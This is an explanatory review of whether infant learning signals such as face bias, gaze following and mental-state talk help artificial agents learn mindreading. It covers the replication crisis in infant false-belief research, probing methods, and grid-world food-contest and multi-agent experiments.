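# Infant Learning Signals for Training Artificial Agents in Mindreading

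## What mindreading is and what infants have to learn it from

Mindreading, which psychologists also call theory of mind, is the ability to work out what another agent sees, knows, wants, intends or believes, and to use the answer. An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a program playing a game. People who build artificial agents want them to mindread because a machine that works alongside humans has to anticipate what they will do. Infants have a lot of help in learning to mindread, from an inborn interest in faces to years of conversation. Most artificial agents get little besides a score for succeeding at a task, which may or may not be enough to learn mindreading from.

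Suppose a woman leaves her keys on the hall table and goes upstairs. While she is there, her husband hangs them on a hook in the kitchen. When she comes down in her coat, he expects her to walk to the hall table. His prediction draws on several facts about her: she wants her keys (a goal), she did not see him move them (perception), so she does not know where they are (knowledge), and she thinks they are still on the table (a false belief).

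The belief is the hard part, because everything the husband knows about the keys points to the kitchen. Psychologists use the Sally-Anne task to test whether a child understands false beliefs. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is out, and the child says where Sally will look. As *Three-year-olds' theories of mind in actions and words* explains, a child who considers only what Sally wants and where the marble really is will answer "the box", and so fail despite understanding Sally's goal. Children also acquire the parts of mindreading at different ages. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* dates an understanding of other people's desires to about 18 months and of their false beliefs to four or five years. It places an understanding of differing beliefs and of the link between seeing and knowing between those ages,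 possibly in a different order for Chinese children. An artificial agent could likewise have one part of mindreading and lack the rest.

### Labels, rewards and prediction errors

In supervised learning, the learner gets examples with the correct answers attached. It guesses, compares its guess with the answer, and adjusts itself to reduce the error. For mindreading, an example might be a picture of a room with the label "the man at the window cannot see the cup". Some labels don't have to be written by anyone. If the learner is predicting what will happen next, it can check its prediction against what actually happens.

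Reinforcement learning has no correct answers. The agent is in some state (its current situation), takes an action, receives a reward, which is just a number, and lands in a new state. Its aim is usually to maximise a discounted sum of future rewards,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9, ten steps of delay cut a reward of 1 to about 0.35.

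The agent learns from the difference between the reward it expected and what it got. Bolenz, Reiter and Eppinger (2017), in *Developmental Changes in Learning*, illustrate this with ice cream. A customer expects chocolate to be worth 0.6, and it turns out to be worth 1. The reward prediction error is 0.4. She then moves her expectation by some fraction of the error, the learning rate; at a rate of 0.5 her new expectation is 0.8. Where the action leads on to further choices, the calculation has to include them:

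δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the value the agent expected from action a in state s, r is the reward it received, and Q(s′, a′) is what it expects from its next action in the new state. (Bolenz and colleagues leave out γ, which makes no difference in an ice-cream parlour where nothing comes next.)

A reward prediction error of 0.4 shows that chocolate was better than expected, but not why. This seriously limits its use for learning about someone else's mind. When a young ape takes a banana near a stronger rival and gets away with it, the rival may have been unable to see the banana, asleep, or full. The reward is the same in each case, so the ape has to take many more bananas to tell these explanations apart. A label reading "the rival cannot see it" would immediately identify the right one.

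### Where the question comes from

Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, has given neuroscientists a working model of how brains recognise objects. In *What deep learning can tell us about higher cognitive functions like mindreading?*, Aru and Vicente (2018) credited this success to plentiful natural images to train on, a clear objective (name the object) and good brain recordings to compare with the networks. They argued that mindreading had none of these, and the missing objective worried them most. Mindreading might serve communication or deception, but nobody knows how to express either as a number to maximise.

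Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello set a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee facing each other, with two walls between them, and placed some food where only the subordinate could see it. The subordinate got more food in that condition, evidently by taking account of what its rival could see. Food is an easy reward to program, and Aru and Vicente's group trained simulated agents on a similar contest. The agents learned some basic perspective-taking. Aru and Vicente concluded that reward can teach part of mindreading, but they did not expect contests over food to teach its more complex forms. They thought agents would probably need the learning signals that infants have.

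A system that attends to whatever is most striking, novel or frequent will learn about those things, which may not include other people's eyes. Even a crude inborn detector for face-like patterns changes this by turning the infant towards faces. The rest of the brain then receives more data about faces, and the infant learns about people faster.

This is plausible, but it does not follow from the missing objective, because an objective for something else might produce mindreading along the way. Aru and Vicente also did not rule out plain supervision. Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues had already trained a network, without any infant-like bias, to predict how simple agents would move around a grid. Aru and Vicente replied that this network could observe everything and never acted, and that biases would help in more complex surroundings. They presented this as a judgement and left the limits of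 supervision to future research.

Some of their premises have held up badly, above all the view that training on huge collections of text would never produce agents able to communicate meaningfully with humans. They took this view from theorists who hold that communication depends on mindreading. Language models, which learn first and mostly from text, now converse with people routinely. Both men had changed their position by the end of 2022, when *Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022) suggested that agents might need the capabilities of large language models. Text also supplies the large training database that mindreading was thought to lack. Text alone may not be enough, though. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, Van Dijk and colleagues, 2023) found that models without further tuning mostly failed mindreading tests, and suggested that the tuning helps by rewarding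 cooperative communication, but the models tested are now several generations old. The prediction that scaling up existing algorithms would not reach human-level mindreading is hard to judge, because language models changed the data and the objective as well as the scale.

Aru and Vicente assumed that infants have core mindreading skills before they can talk. That premise has also weakened. Schuwerk and Rakoczy describe a serious replication crisis in the infant studies, which leaves it unclear when children develop the full ability to represent beliefs.

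The point about objectives has held up better, and the later paper sharpened it. Aru and colleagues observe that nobody thinks children learn to mindread by repeating the Sally-Anne task. An agent trained on one task is pushed to collect reward on it by any means that works. In the food contest, it could do well by learning a behaviour rule that links its rival's position and orientation to the position of the food, without representing what the rival sees. They did not show that the agents had learned such a rule, only that the task allowed it.

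### What "reward is enough" could mean

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) take the opposing view in *Reward is enough*. They propose that abilities such as perception, language and social intelligence need no objectives of their own, because all of them can arise from maximising a single reward in a rich enough environment. For example, a squirrel that only minimises its hunger still has to find nuts, remember where it put them, and bluff so that others do not steal them. They argue that because other agents are part of the environment, an agent that can anticipate and influence them will usually collect more reward, so maximising reward will produce social intelligence if the environment demands it.

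This is hard to deny as a claim about what is possible in principle, partly because so much depends on the "if". It is also a claim about behaviour. When a behaviour rule earns as much reward as an inference about someone's mind, maximising reward gives no reason to prefer the inference.

Two related disputes are easy to confuse with this one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) examines Richard Sutton's older idea that any goal can be expressed as maximising a single number. That idea is about which goals reward can express, whereas Silver and colleagues are interested in the abilities that come from pursuing a goal. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues that reward should be a list of numbers because intelligent agents have to balance conflicting objectives. This is a side issue for mindreading, since the young ape would know no more about why its rival stayed put if it received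 separate scores for food and safety.

Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how much experience the learning would take. They say that its speed will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the learner's built-in biases, and that one can construct environments in which learning fails. They conjecture that powerful agents in complex environments will learn successfully in practice. It is therefore possible that task reward suffices in principle but that no laboratory will ever run an agent long enough to see it.

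Silver and colleagues disagree very little with Aru and Vicente once reward includes social reward. Heyes (2019), in *Précis of Cognitive Gadgets*, sees signs that humans have an unusually strong inborn tendency to enjoy events that their own actions cause, typically other people's responses. Suppose that a designer writes this enjoyment into an agent's reward and the agent learns to mindread. Silver and colleagues could count the result as support for their view, since they put no limit on what a reward measures and allow for innate knowledge, such as what a newborn gazelle needs to run from a lion before it can learn about lions. Aru and Vicente could count it as support too, since the agent learned from a signal that infants have.

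From here on, "is reward enough?" means "does an agent learn to mindread from task reward alone, given as much experience as is feasible?" This practical version is the one worth testing, because experiments cannot refute the claim that reward is enough in principle. Its defenders can always blame a failure on too little training or too simple a world.

### Inborn or taught

What a designer has to add depends partly on what infants start with, and psychologists have argued about that for decades.

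Some researchers think that evolution has supplied specialised machinery for mindreading, which matures early. Leslie, Friedman and German (2004) describe a mechanism in the core architecture of the brain that is specialised for learning about mental states and starts children attributing beliefs and desires. They argue that three-year-olds fail the Sally-Anne task because reasoning well about a belief's content also requires a selection process that works by inhibition, and this develops slowly, through the preschool years and beyond. *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science* (Langley, Cirstea and colleagues, 2022) summarises Simon Baron-Cohen's model, in which infants tell animate from inanimate motion at around six months and, by twelve months, can represent their own perception, another person's, and the object of both. Renée Baillargeon and others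 added experiments in which infants' looking behaviour seemed to show that they expect people to act on false beliefs, but these findings are among those now affected by the replication crisis.

In *The cultural evolution of mind reading*, Heyes and Frith (2014) argue that explicit mindreading, like reading print, is a skill that one generation teaches the next. Heyes's strongest evidence comes from deaf signers in Nicaragua. The first cohort learned the local sign language when it had very few words for mental states, and later did worse on a false-belief test than a second cohort that had learned a richer version. The first cohort was ten years older, which should have helped if children learned to understand minds through introspection or private theorising.

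Heyes also cites a study of five-year-old twins, in which identical pairs were no more alike in mindreading than fraternal pairs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because twin studies explain differences between children, and a mechanism that every child has would produce no such differences. Langley and colleagues mention a smaller study of three-year-olds that did find some genetic influence.

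Critics of the comparison with print include Strickland and Jacob, in *Why reading minds is not like reading words*. The comparison depends partly on the claim that mindreading varies between cultures as much as reading does. Roby and Scott (2016), in *Rethinking the Relationship between Social Experience and False-Belief Understanding*, accept that children with richer social experience do better on the standard tests. They argue that the experience helps children use an ability they already have, by affecting attention, inference, retrieval and the production of a response. That account could be extended to the Nicaraguan signers, but it would have to explain why adults who had lived among other people all their lives still could not use the ability well.

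If Leslie and colleagues are right, the designer of an artificial agent should build in a part of the network that can hold another agent's version of the facts apart from the agent's own, and a way to stop the agent from defaulting to its own. Experience would then fill in the details. If Heyes is right, the designer has much less to build. Her "starter kit" consists of social motivation, attention biases towards people, and powerful general-purpose learning and self-control. The rest comes from other people, so the designer's effort should go into giving the agent company, teaching and conversation.

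The two positions overlap. Heyes and Frith grant that many of the raw materials for mindreading are inborn, and the mechanism that Leslie and colleagues describe is a device for learning. Neither position shows that a machine must acquire mindreading the way humans do. Designers can take ideas from what infants have, but they can only find out whether a signal helps by training an agent with and without it.

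### The candidate signals

Most of the ages in the table come from Heyes and from Langley and colleagues. The ages are approximate, and some are disputed. An auxiliary prediction is an extra prediction that a network is trained to make alongside its main task.

| What the infant gets | Roughly when | Machine equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| A pull towards faces, voices and living movement | From birth; a preference for faces making eye contact by 4 months | Attention bias: a simple detector that steers the camera, or extra weight on inputs from other agents |
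| Curiosity about other people | No clear starting age | Intrinsic reward for learning to predict other agents |
| Pleasure when others respond | Inborn, according to Heyes | Reward term for another agent's attention, response or approval |
| Other people's gaze as a pointer to interesting things | 2–4 months; more selective at 6–12 months | Label for where the other is looking, or reward for what the agent finds there |
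| Joint attention with a caregiver | About 12 months | Reward or label for attending to the same object as a partner |
| The sight of people pursuing goals | Living and lifeless motion told apart at about 6 months; desires and intentions at 14–18 months | Auxiliary prediction of another agent's next action or goal; recordings of agents at work |
| The experience of acting | Throughout infancy | Data from the agent's own actions, in a network that also processes the actions of others |
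| Talk about what people think, want and know | Builds up through the preschool years; false beliefs at about 4 | Text or speech rich in mental-state words, then labels or rewards for correct answers |

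## Choosing the ability to train and the test for it

Mindreading covers too much to be the target of a single experiment. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, complains that researchers have built models of parts of it without defining the whole, and so have been "shooting in the dark". A designer can manage without a definition of the whole, but has to pick one ability, say how an agent with it would behave differently from one without it, and find a test that detects the difference. Research on children is a good guide to which abilities come first, but on testing it is most useful for showing how tests can go wrong.

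### Four abilities in order of difficulty

Imagine a learner and a partner facing each other across a table, with a red cup, a blue cup and a small screen between them.

| Ability | What the learner can work out | Usual age in children | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goals | After several reaches for the red cup, the partner will go for it again even if the cups have swapped places | 6–12 months | Good for simple, familiar actions; disputed for the swap |
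| What another sees (level 1) | The screen hides the blue cup from the partner | About 2 years, with signs from 12 months | Good when the child is dealing with the other person directly |
| How it appears to them (level 2) | A figure that looks like a 6 from here looks like a 9 from the partner's side | About 4 years | Good, with some claims for earlier ages |
| False belief | The partner will look for the cup in its old place if someone moved it while the partner was out | 4–5 years | Good for spoken answers; disputed for infants |

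Zimmer (2025), in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development*, reviews the research behind most of these ages. Infants do best with goals. Elsner and Adam (2021), in *Infants' Goal Prediction for Simple Action Events*, conclude that they can predict the outcome of a simple action, such as a grasp, within their first year. The swapped cups are harder. An influential 2012 experiment suggested that 11-month-olds look ahead to the familiar object in its new place, but when Ganglmayer (2019) tested this in two laboratories, children mostly expected the hand to repeat its old movement. So even for goals, the easiest of the four, it takes a careful test to tell "she wants that cup" from "her hand goes left". (The Baby Intuitions Benchmark puts similar scenes to machines.)

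Level 1 has broader support. One-year-olds will help a person who does not know where something is, but not a person who does, and they sometimes turn to a stranger instead of their own parent when the stranger is more likely to have the answer. Zimmer also notes that children at this age can tell which objects are new to someone they have been playing with, but not to someone they have only watched.

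False belief seems to build on simpler abilities. Asakura and Inui (2016), in *A Bayesian Framework for False Belief Reasoning in Children*, modelled a task in which a child finds a toy pig in a plaster box and then has to say what Peter, who has never looked inside, thinks is in it. Their formula for the chance of a correct answer is

P(correct) = π_B π_V (1 − ε) + (1 − π_B π_V) δ

π_V is the chance that the child registers that Peter has not seen inside, and π_B is the chance that the child can credit Peter with a belief unlike the child's own. The terms ε and δ are small allowances for odd guesses and lapses of memory. Without them the formula is π_B × π_V, so if π_V is 80% and π_B is 70% for a group of children, they should pass the whole task about 56% of the time. The model fits results from preschoolers in several countries well. This does not prove that children's minds carry out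 the multiplication, but it is a good reason to test an agent on each part as well as on the whole task, since an agent that fails a false-belief test may lack only one of the two abilities.

### Reading infants' expectations from their eyes

Infants cannot answer questions, so psychologists show them events and time how long they look. These are called looking-time or violation-of-expectation experiments, and a longer look suggests surprise. *Do 15-Month-Old Infants Understand False Beliefs?* (Onishi and Baillargeon, 2005) reports the best-known one. An actor hid a toy in one of two boxes, and the toy then moved to the other box, sometimes without the actor's knowledge. Infants looked longer when an actor with a false belief about the toy's location reached into the box that held it. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that 15-month-olds already expect people to act on their beliefs.

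It is hard to tell from a long stare what the infant had expected instead. The infants may have thought only that the actor was ignorant and would therefore get it wrong. To find out, *Action Anticipation through Attribution of False Belief By Two-Year-Olds* (Southgate, Senju and Csibra, 2007) used anticipatory looking, in which an eye tracker records where a child looks before the actor acts. Two-year-olds watched a puppet bear put a ball in one of two boxes. A light and a chime then signalled that an actor was about to reach through the window above one of them. In the test, the actor turned away when a phone rang, and the bear took the ball off the screen so that it could not draw the child's eyes. When the actor turned back and the chime sounded, 17 of 20 children looked first at the window above the box where the actor falsely believed the ball was.

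Those 20 children were left from an original 36. Southgate and colleagues had dropped 11 because they did not look to the correct window in a warm-up trial, where the actor knew where the ball was. This was sensible, because a child who isn't predicting anything can't reveal a prediction about beliefs, but it meant that the result rested on a small, selected group.

Two of the three original authors later helped repeat the study. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 children in Copenhagen and Budapest with the original films. After exclusions, 22 of the remaining 49 children looked first to the correct side, no better than chance. Only 49 of 90 attentive children had predicted the actor's reach in the warm-up, which involved no false belief, so the method failed to elicit reliable predictions even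 before it tested beliefs. Schuwerk, Priewasser and colleagues (2018), in *The robustness and generalizability of findings on spontaneous false belief sensitivity*, had already failed twice to reproduce the original result, with 48 and then 78 children.

The successes that did turn up had a simpler explanation. In one version of the test, the bear removes the ball from the box where the actor last saw it, so a child who just looks at the ball's last location gets the right answer. In the other version, the bear first moves the ball to the second box behind the actor's back. Kulke, Johannsen and Rakoczy (2019), in *Why can some implicit Theory of Mind tasks be replicated and others cannot?*, point out that earlier replications had worked reliably only for the first version. Adults also did poorly in *Is implicit Theory of Mind real but hard to detect?*, where their first looks were at chance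 in both versions. Since adults can understand false beliefs, the measure must be partly at fault.

Looking-time studies have fared somewhat better, although Zimmer also lists failed replications of Onishi and Baillargeon and a meta-analysis that found signs of publication bias. Newer studies with other designs have also had positive results. *Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports three experiments with 118 toddlers aged 15 months, which found evidence that toddlers judge helpers partly by what the helpers believed. Nobody has shown that infants lack an understanding of false belief, but the evidence that they have one is much weaker than it looked in 2010.

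### The ManyBabies 2 study

The ManyBabies 2 consortium was set up to resolve this, and its members include Baillargeon and Southgate as well as researchers who had failed to replicate their work. The group decided to start with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is more basic than false belief. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults, tested in 47 laboratories. Zimmer, a co-author, reprints the full manuscript.

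Participants watched a cartoon bear chase a mouse. The mouse ran through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, came out of one of its two exits and hid in the box beside that exit, and the bear followed. In the test, which came after four rounds, the mouse hid in one box and then switched to the other. The bear watched the switch in the knowledge condition, but in the ignorance condition it stood outside a door with its back turned and didn't see the mouse hide in either box. The bear then entered the tunnel and the picture froze for four seconds, while the eye tracker recorded which exit the participant was watching.

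Someone who keeps track of what the bear knows should look at the mouse's exit more in the knowledge condition. Adults did, spending about 58% of their looking on that exit when the bear knew and 38% when it did not, according to the fitted model. Toddlers showed the reverse pattern, at about 56% and 66%. The films themselves did not cause this, because toddlers had predicted the bear's movements well in pilot studies and in the warm-up rounds.

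Schuwerk and colleagues offer several explanations and call all of them speculative. While the mouse was changing boxes, adults glanced back and forth between the mouse and the watching bear, but toddlers mostly kept their eyes on the mouse, so they may never have registered what the bear saw. Or they may have lost interest in the knowledge condition because it looked like a fifth warm-up trial. The explanation most generous to toddlers is that they expected the mouse to give its hiding place away so that the game could go on, in which case the same glance would mean something different in a toddler than in an adult.

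Infants' glances are therefore a poor benchmark for artificial agents. A claim that an agent has "the false-belief understanding of a 15-month-old" has no agreed meaning. It makes more sense to compare agents with two-year-olds on level 1, in tasks where the child has to do something for or with another person, and with four- and five-year-olds on level 2 and false belief. Text-based belief tests for language models already follow the tasks for older children.

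Infants' learning signals are still worth trying, because gaze following could help an agent whether or not infants understand beliefs. But the dispute affects which signals look promising for which ability. If children come to understand false belief only at about four, years of conversation could have contributed, and a designer should not expect an attention bias towards faces to be enough for an agent to learn it.

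### The chimpanzees and the behaviour rule

Hare and colleagues' contest between a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee tests level 1. Aru and Vicente's group modelled their simulated contest on it. The experimenters put out two pieces of food, one that both animals could see and one that a barrier hid from the dominant. The subordinate could simply have watched where the dominant went and gone elsewhere, so in some trials the experimenters gave the subordinate a short head start, which made it choose before the dominant moved. It still tended to go for the hidden piece. In a follow-up, the subordinate always watched the experimenters put the food on its side of a barrier, out of the dominant's sight. The experimenters varied whether the dominant watched too. Subordinates did better when the dominant had not watched, and also when the experimenters replaced a dominant that had watched with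 one that had not.

The obvious interpretation is that the subordinate knows what its rival has seen. A sceptic could argue instead that it has learned a behaviour rule of avoiding food that a rival has faced. Chimpanzees live among stronger animals and have had plenty of chances to learn that trying to take food in front of a dominant's face has bad results. The rule can also explain the results with the barrier, if "faced" means with nothing in between, and with the replaced dominant, if the subordinate remembers which rival faced the food.

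The objection has lasted because a mindreader relies on the same cues as someone following a behaviour rule. The mindreader infers from "he was facing the food" that "he has seen it", and then that "he will go for it", while the rule links the first directly to the last. When the cues and the predicted outcome are the same, both produce the same behaviour. Southgate and colleagues conceded that a child could succeed in their own experiment by using the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. They thought this unlikely because explaining everything that two-year-olds do would require a great many such rules.

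Suppose there are four ways to tell whether a rival knows about some food (its gaze, a wall in between, its absence, another animal's call) and five things to do about it (take the food, wait, hide it, distract the rival, warn a friend). A learner with a separate rule for each pairing of cue and action needs 4 × 5 = 20 links. A learner that first works out "he knows" or "he doesn't know" needs only 4 + 5 = 9. If a fifth cue is added, the first learner has to link it to each action in turn, while the second links it once and all five actions change. An experimenter can look for this difference by teaching the new cue in one task and testing it in another.

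Infant researchers have tried related tests. *Fourteen- to Eighteen-Month-Old Infants Use Explicit Linguistic Information* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which someone moved a ball while its owner was away and then told her, "The ball is in the cup!" The infants looked longer if she went to the old place. A rule about where people last saw things gives the wrong prediction here, because she had not seen the ball move. However, *Infants Generalize Beliefs Across Individuals* (Burnside, Neumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2020) reports that 16-month-olds applied one person's belief to a newcomer who had seen nothing. This suggests that they lack a real understanding of belief, which should keep track of who believes what. A third approach is to give the learner private experience of a new object that blocks sight, as in the blindfold or "goggles" test.

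None of these results settles the matter, since a sceptic can always explain them with a longer rule. It may be better to treat the difference between rule-following and mindreading as one of degree. A learner that links one cue to one action has a rule, while one that combines many cues into a record of what each partner has seen, and uses that record for many actions, has most of what people mean by mindreading. Many cases lie between these two, including some human behaviour. Aru and colleagues note that busy adults fall back on heuristics. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children develop in two steps. In their account, toddlers first respond well to a misinformed person while dealing with them face to face, and only at preschool age can they reflect on that person's belief from the outside and understand that a belief can misrepresent the world. Although this theory doesn't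 describe a gradual progression, it does allow for a child who has only part of the ability.

The graded view is useful to a designer because it leads to measuring how many new cues, partners and situations the agent can handle before it fails.

### Running the comparison

Level 1 is a sensible first target because the evidence from children is good and a simulator can calculate exactly what each agent sees, which gives the correct answers automatically. The experiment needs two arms, or groups of training runs. Agents in the first arm get only task reward, such as a point for each piece of food they eat and a penalty for running into the rival. Agents in the second arm get the same reward plus the signal under study, such as a label for whether the rival can see the food.

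The two arms should otherwise match, with the same network, the same number of steps in the world and the same effort spent on tuning. An extra label adds computation at every step, so the arm without it should get either longer training or a dummy task of the same size, such as predicting the colour of the nearest wall. Neural networks often learn better with any additional prediction to make, so without the dummy task a designer could credit a social signal with a benefit that came only from having something extra to predict.

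The test comes after training, with the network frozen so that it cannot learn new rules during the test. The most important part is the held-out partner, an agent whose behaviour the learner never met in training. This partner must differ in a way that helps show which cue the learner uses. If every rival in training looked straight ahead, the direction of a rival's body was as good a cue as what it could see, and another rival of the same kind will not separate the two. A rival that turns its head independently of its body will, and so will a short-sighted one, provided that the learner has had some chance to find out that it is short-sighted. New layouts can also separate rules that worked equally well in training. For example, an agent that has learned "walls make food safe" will make mistakes with a window, which blocks movement but not sight, and with a curtain, which blocks sight but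 not movement.

Trials with no rival are also worth including. They serve the same purpose as the warm-up trials in the infant studies. If an agent ignores food when it is alone, we can't learn anything from its ignoring food near a rival.

Behaviour on these tests shows how far the ability stretches. To learn how the agent does it, researchers can look inside the network. At any moment the activity of one of its layers is a list of numbers, h. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on such lists:

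p = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in the layer's output by a weight, adds the results and an offset b, and converts the total to a probability p that the rival can see the food. If p is accurate in layouts that the probe was not trained on, the layer carries that information in an easily readable form. The same kind of probe should also be trained on the raw input and on the output of an untrained network. If it does equally well there, training the network has not made the information easier to read.

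A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information. The agent has to represent walls and the rival's heading anyway to avoid collisions. A probe may be able to decode the rival's line of sight from these representations even if no later part of the network uses it. The agent could be choosing its moves by distance alone.

To check for use, the researcher has to change the activity and watch what the agent does. Aru and colleagues recommend this kind of intervention, which is far easier in a network than in a brain. One simple version replaces h with

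h′ = h − 2(w · h + b) w / ‖w‖²

This reverses the sign of w · h + b, so the probe's output changes from "can see" to "cannot see" with equal confidence, while the rest of the activity stays the same. If the agent relies on this information, it should now go for food in full view of its rival. A change of the same size in a random direction should not have this effect, nor should the reversal when no rival is present. If the agent's behavior doesn't change, the result is harder to interpret, because the network may also hold the information elsewhere.

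Even a clean result is ambiguous if the rivals in the probe's training scenes saw everything they faced. The probe may have learned to detect what a rival is facing rather than what it can see, and the agent may have learned the same thing. The scenes used to train the probe therefore need windows and curtains too.

Finally, there is chance. Two runs of the same arm can end up with quite different scores because they start from different random numbers. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each arm has 10 runs, that the score is the percentage of correct choices with held-out partners, and that scores within an arm have a standard deviation of 8 points. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

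√(8²/10 + 8²/10) ≈ 3.6 points

With so few runs, a difference has to be at least about 2.1 standard errors, or 7.5 points, to pass the usual 95% test. A smaller gap may be noise. Ten runs are also too few to detect a true gap of 7.5 points reliably, because the measured gap would fall below the threshold by chance about half the time. The true gap would have to be nearly 11 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Testing each agent on thousands more episodes hardly helps, because the variation is between runs. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

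In some runs, the agent will not learn even to collect food. The researcher should decide before training starts which runs will count, and should also report the result with the failed runs included. Southgate and colleagues had a good reason for excluding children who failed the warm-up, but later studies still did not reproduce their result of 17 out of 20.

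## Training agents on task reward alone

Aru and Vicente's group trained the subordinate agent in their simulated food contest on task reward alone. Its best version learned almost perfectly to eat only the food that the dominant agent could not see (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020, *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*). But the task turned out to need very little mindreading. In more demanding worlds, agents trained on reward have learned to take account of their partners in some cases but not in others.

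### The food contest on a grid

The contest takes place on a grid of 11 by 11 or 13 by 13 squares. The subordinate starts somewhere in the leftmost column, and the dominant and one piece of food start at random within a block of 5 by 5 squares. Each agent sees the half of the world in front of it. The dominant never moves and affects the game only through where it is looking. The subordinate gets +1,000 for eating food hidden from the dominant, −1,000 for eating food the dominant can see, and −0.1 for every step. An episode (one round of the game) ends when the subordinate eats or after 100 steps.

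Labash and colleagues trained four versions of the subordinate for 20 million steps each. Two had egocentric vision, which shows everything relative to the agent's position and heading. The other two had allocentric vision, which shows the grid as a map. In each pair, one agent moved forwards, backwards, left and right (egocentric movement), and the other moved north, south, east and west. The version with egocentric vision and movement clearly did best. It ate the food in 93.38% of the cases where the dominant could not see it, and left it alone in 99.3% of the cases where the dominant could. The worst version ate food the dominant could not see in only 32.59% of cases.

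Labash and colleagues removed the movement and trained a similar network on labels for whether the dominant agent could see the food. With map vision, the network exceeded 90% accuracy after four passes through the data, whereas with self-centred vision it was still at about 83% after 20.

Under reward, the agent has to reach the food as well as judge whether it is safe. Self-centred vision and movement make reaching it easy, because "forward" is always the right move when the food is straight ahead. An agent with self-centred vision and compass moves can see the food in front of it but has no input showing which way is north. An agent with a map and self-centred moves has to use its own position and heading to work out whether the food is in front of it. This explanation fits the agent with a map and compass moves less well, because that agent can ignore its heading, though it still has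 to compare its own position with the food's, and both vary.

The labels depend only on the dominant and the food. There are 25 × 24 × 4 = 2,400 ways to place the two in the block and face the dominant in one of four directions. On a map, each arrangement looks the same wherever the subordinate starts. In self-centred vision, it shifts up or down with the subordinate's row, so the network has many more pictures to learn. The map network probably had an easier test as well. If the examples were split randomly between training and test, nearly every test arrangement also appeared in training with the subordinate on a different square. A designer who chose inputs by how well they worked with labels would have chosen the wrong ones for an agent that has to act.

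How much mindreading does this reward require? Suppose the food is 10 steps away and the dominant sees it with probability p. Ignoring discounting, going for the food is worth

1000(1 − p) − 1000p − 10 × 0.1 = 999 − 2000p

and waiting out the episode is worth −100 × 0.1 = −10. Going is better when p is below 1009/2000, or about 0.504. If the dominant sees the food half the time, an agent that can tell when it does so earns ½ × 999 + ½ × (−10) = 494.5 on average. An agent that cannot tell earns −1 at best. Practically all of the reward therefore depends on one fact about line of sight.

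The dominant has no wants or beliefs, so a security camera wired to an alarm could take its place. There are also no walls, so "the dominant can see the food" just means that the food is in the half of the grid the dominant faces. An agent can succeed by using the behaviour rule that sceptics suspect chimpanzees use. In three of the four versions, linear probes could decode whether the dominant saw the food, but they probably could have done so in an agent that used this rule too.

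Labash and colleagues also tested the agent on the same starting arrangements it had trained on. Training ran for twenty million steps, with at most 100 per episode, so there were at least 200,000 episodes. The winning version had 26,400 possible starting arrangements (2,400 for each of 11 rows), so in training the agent had started from each one at least seven times on average. The researchers claim only "level 0" perspective-taking, by which they mean level 1 behaviour after extensive training on the same task. Children and chimpanzees pass level 1 tests without such training because they have learned what they need elsewhere.

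Some feeding contests do depend on the opponent's beliefs. *Standoff* (Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues, 2024) hides a large and a small treat in two of five boxes, sometimes swaps them, and sometimes blocks the opponent's view. The opponent gets to the boxes first, so the learner has to predict its choice. For example, the opponent may see only the small treat being hidden and then miss a swap between the two. It will go to the box where it saw the small treat, which now holds the large one, so the learner should go for the small one.

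A small network with no special machinery for mindreading got at least 97% of its choices right when it trained on the full variety of trials. When it trained on a narrow selection, it had trouble with the rest. Michelson and colleagues trained it on labels for the best box. A reward would have given it less information than a label, so there is little reason to expect that reward would have made it generalise better. (Training on language has the same problem: Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*, found that shortcuts alone can score up to 99% on mindreading tasks.)

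### Partners who learn together

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, studied agents whose partners do have aims. Three agents have to cover three landmarks, one each, without bumping into one another. They share a reward, which at each step is

r = −Σᵢ minⱼ dᵢⱼ − c

where dᵢⱼ measures how far agent j is from landmark i, and c counts collisions. Only the agent nearest to each landmark counts, so the team loses points if two agents head for the same one. An agent that can tell where the others are going can take the landmark that is left.

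After 100,000 episodes, the agents had found another way to divide the landmarks, with each agent favouring particular ones. Matiisen and colleagues showed this by pairing each trained agent with two "Sheldon" agents, each of which always goes straight to the same landmark. The table, from one training run, gives two figures for each agent and landmark. The first is how often the agent took that landmark when it and its trained partners succeeded. The second is how often the team covered every landmark when the two Sheldons left only that one free.

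| | Landmark 1 | Landmark 2 | Landmark 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 74% / 65% | 25% / 42% | 1% / 3% |
| Agent 2 | 25% / 28% | 75% / 75% | 0% / 2% |
| Agent 3 | 1% / 5% | 0% / 2% | 99% / 78% |

The trained team covered all three landmarks in 48% of episodes. When an agent was paired with Sheldons, it did better than that if the free landmark was its favourite, and almost always failed if the free landmark was the one it used least. This is called co-adaptation. Agents that train together can settle into fixed roles, so they don't need to watch each other, and the arrangement fails when a new partner joins.

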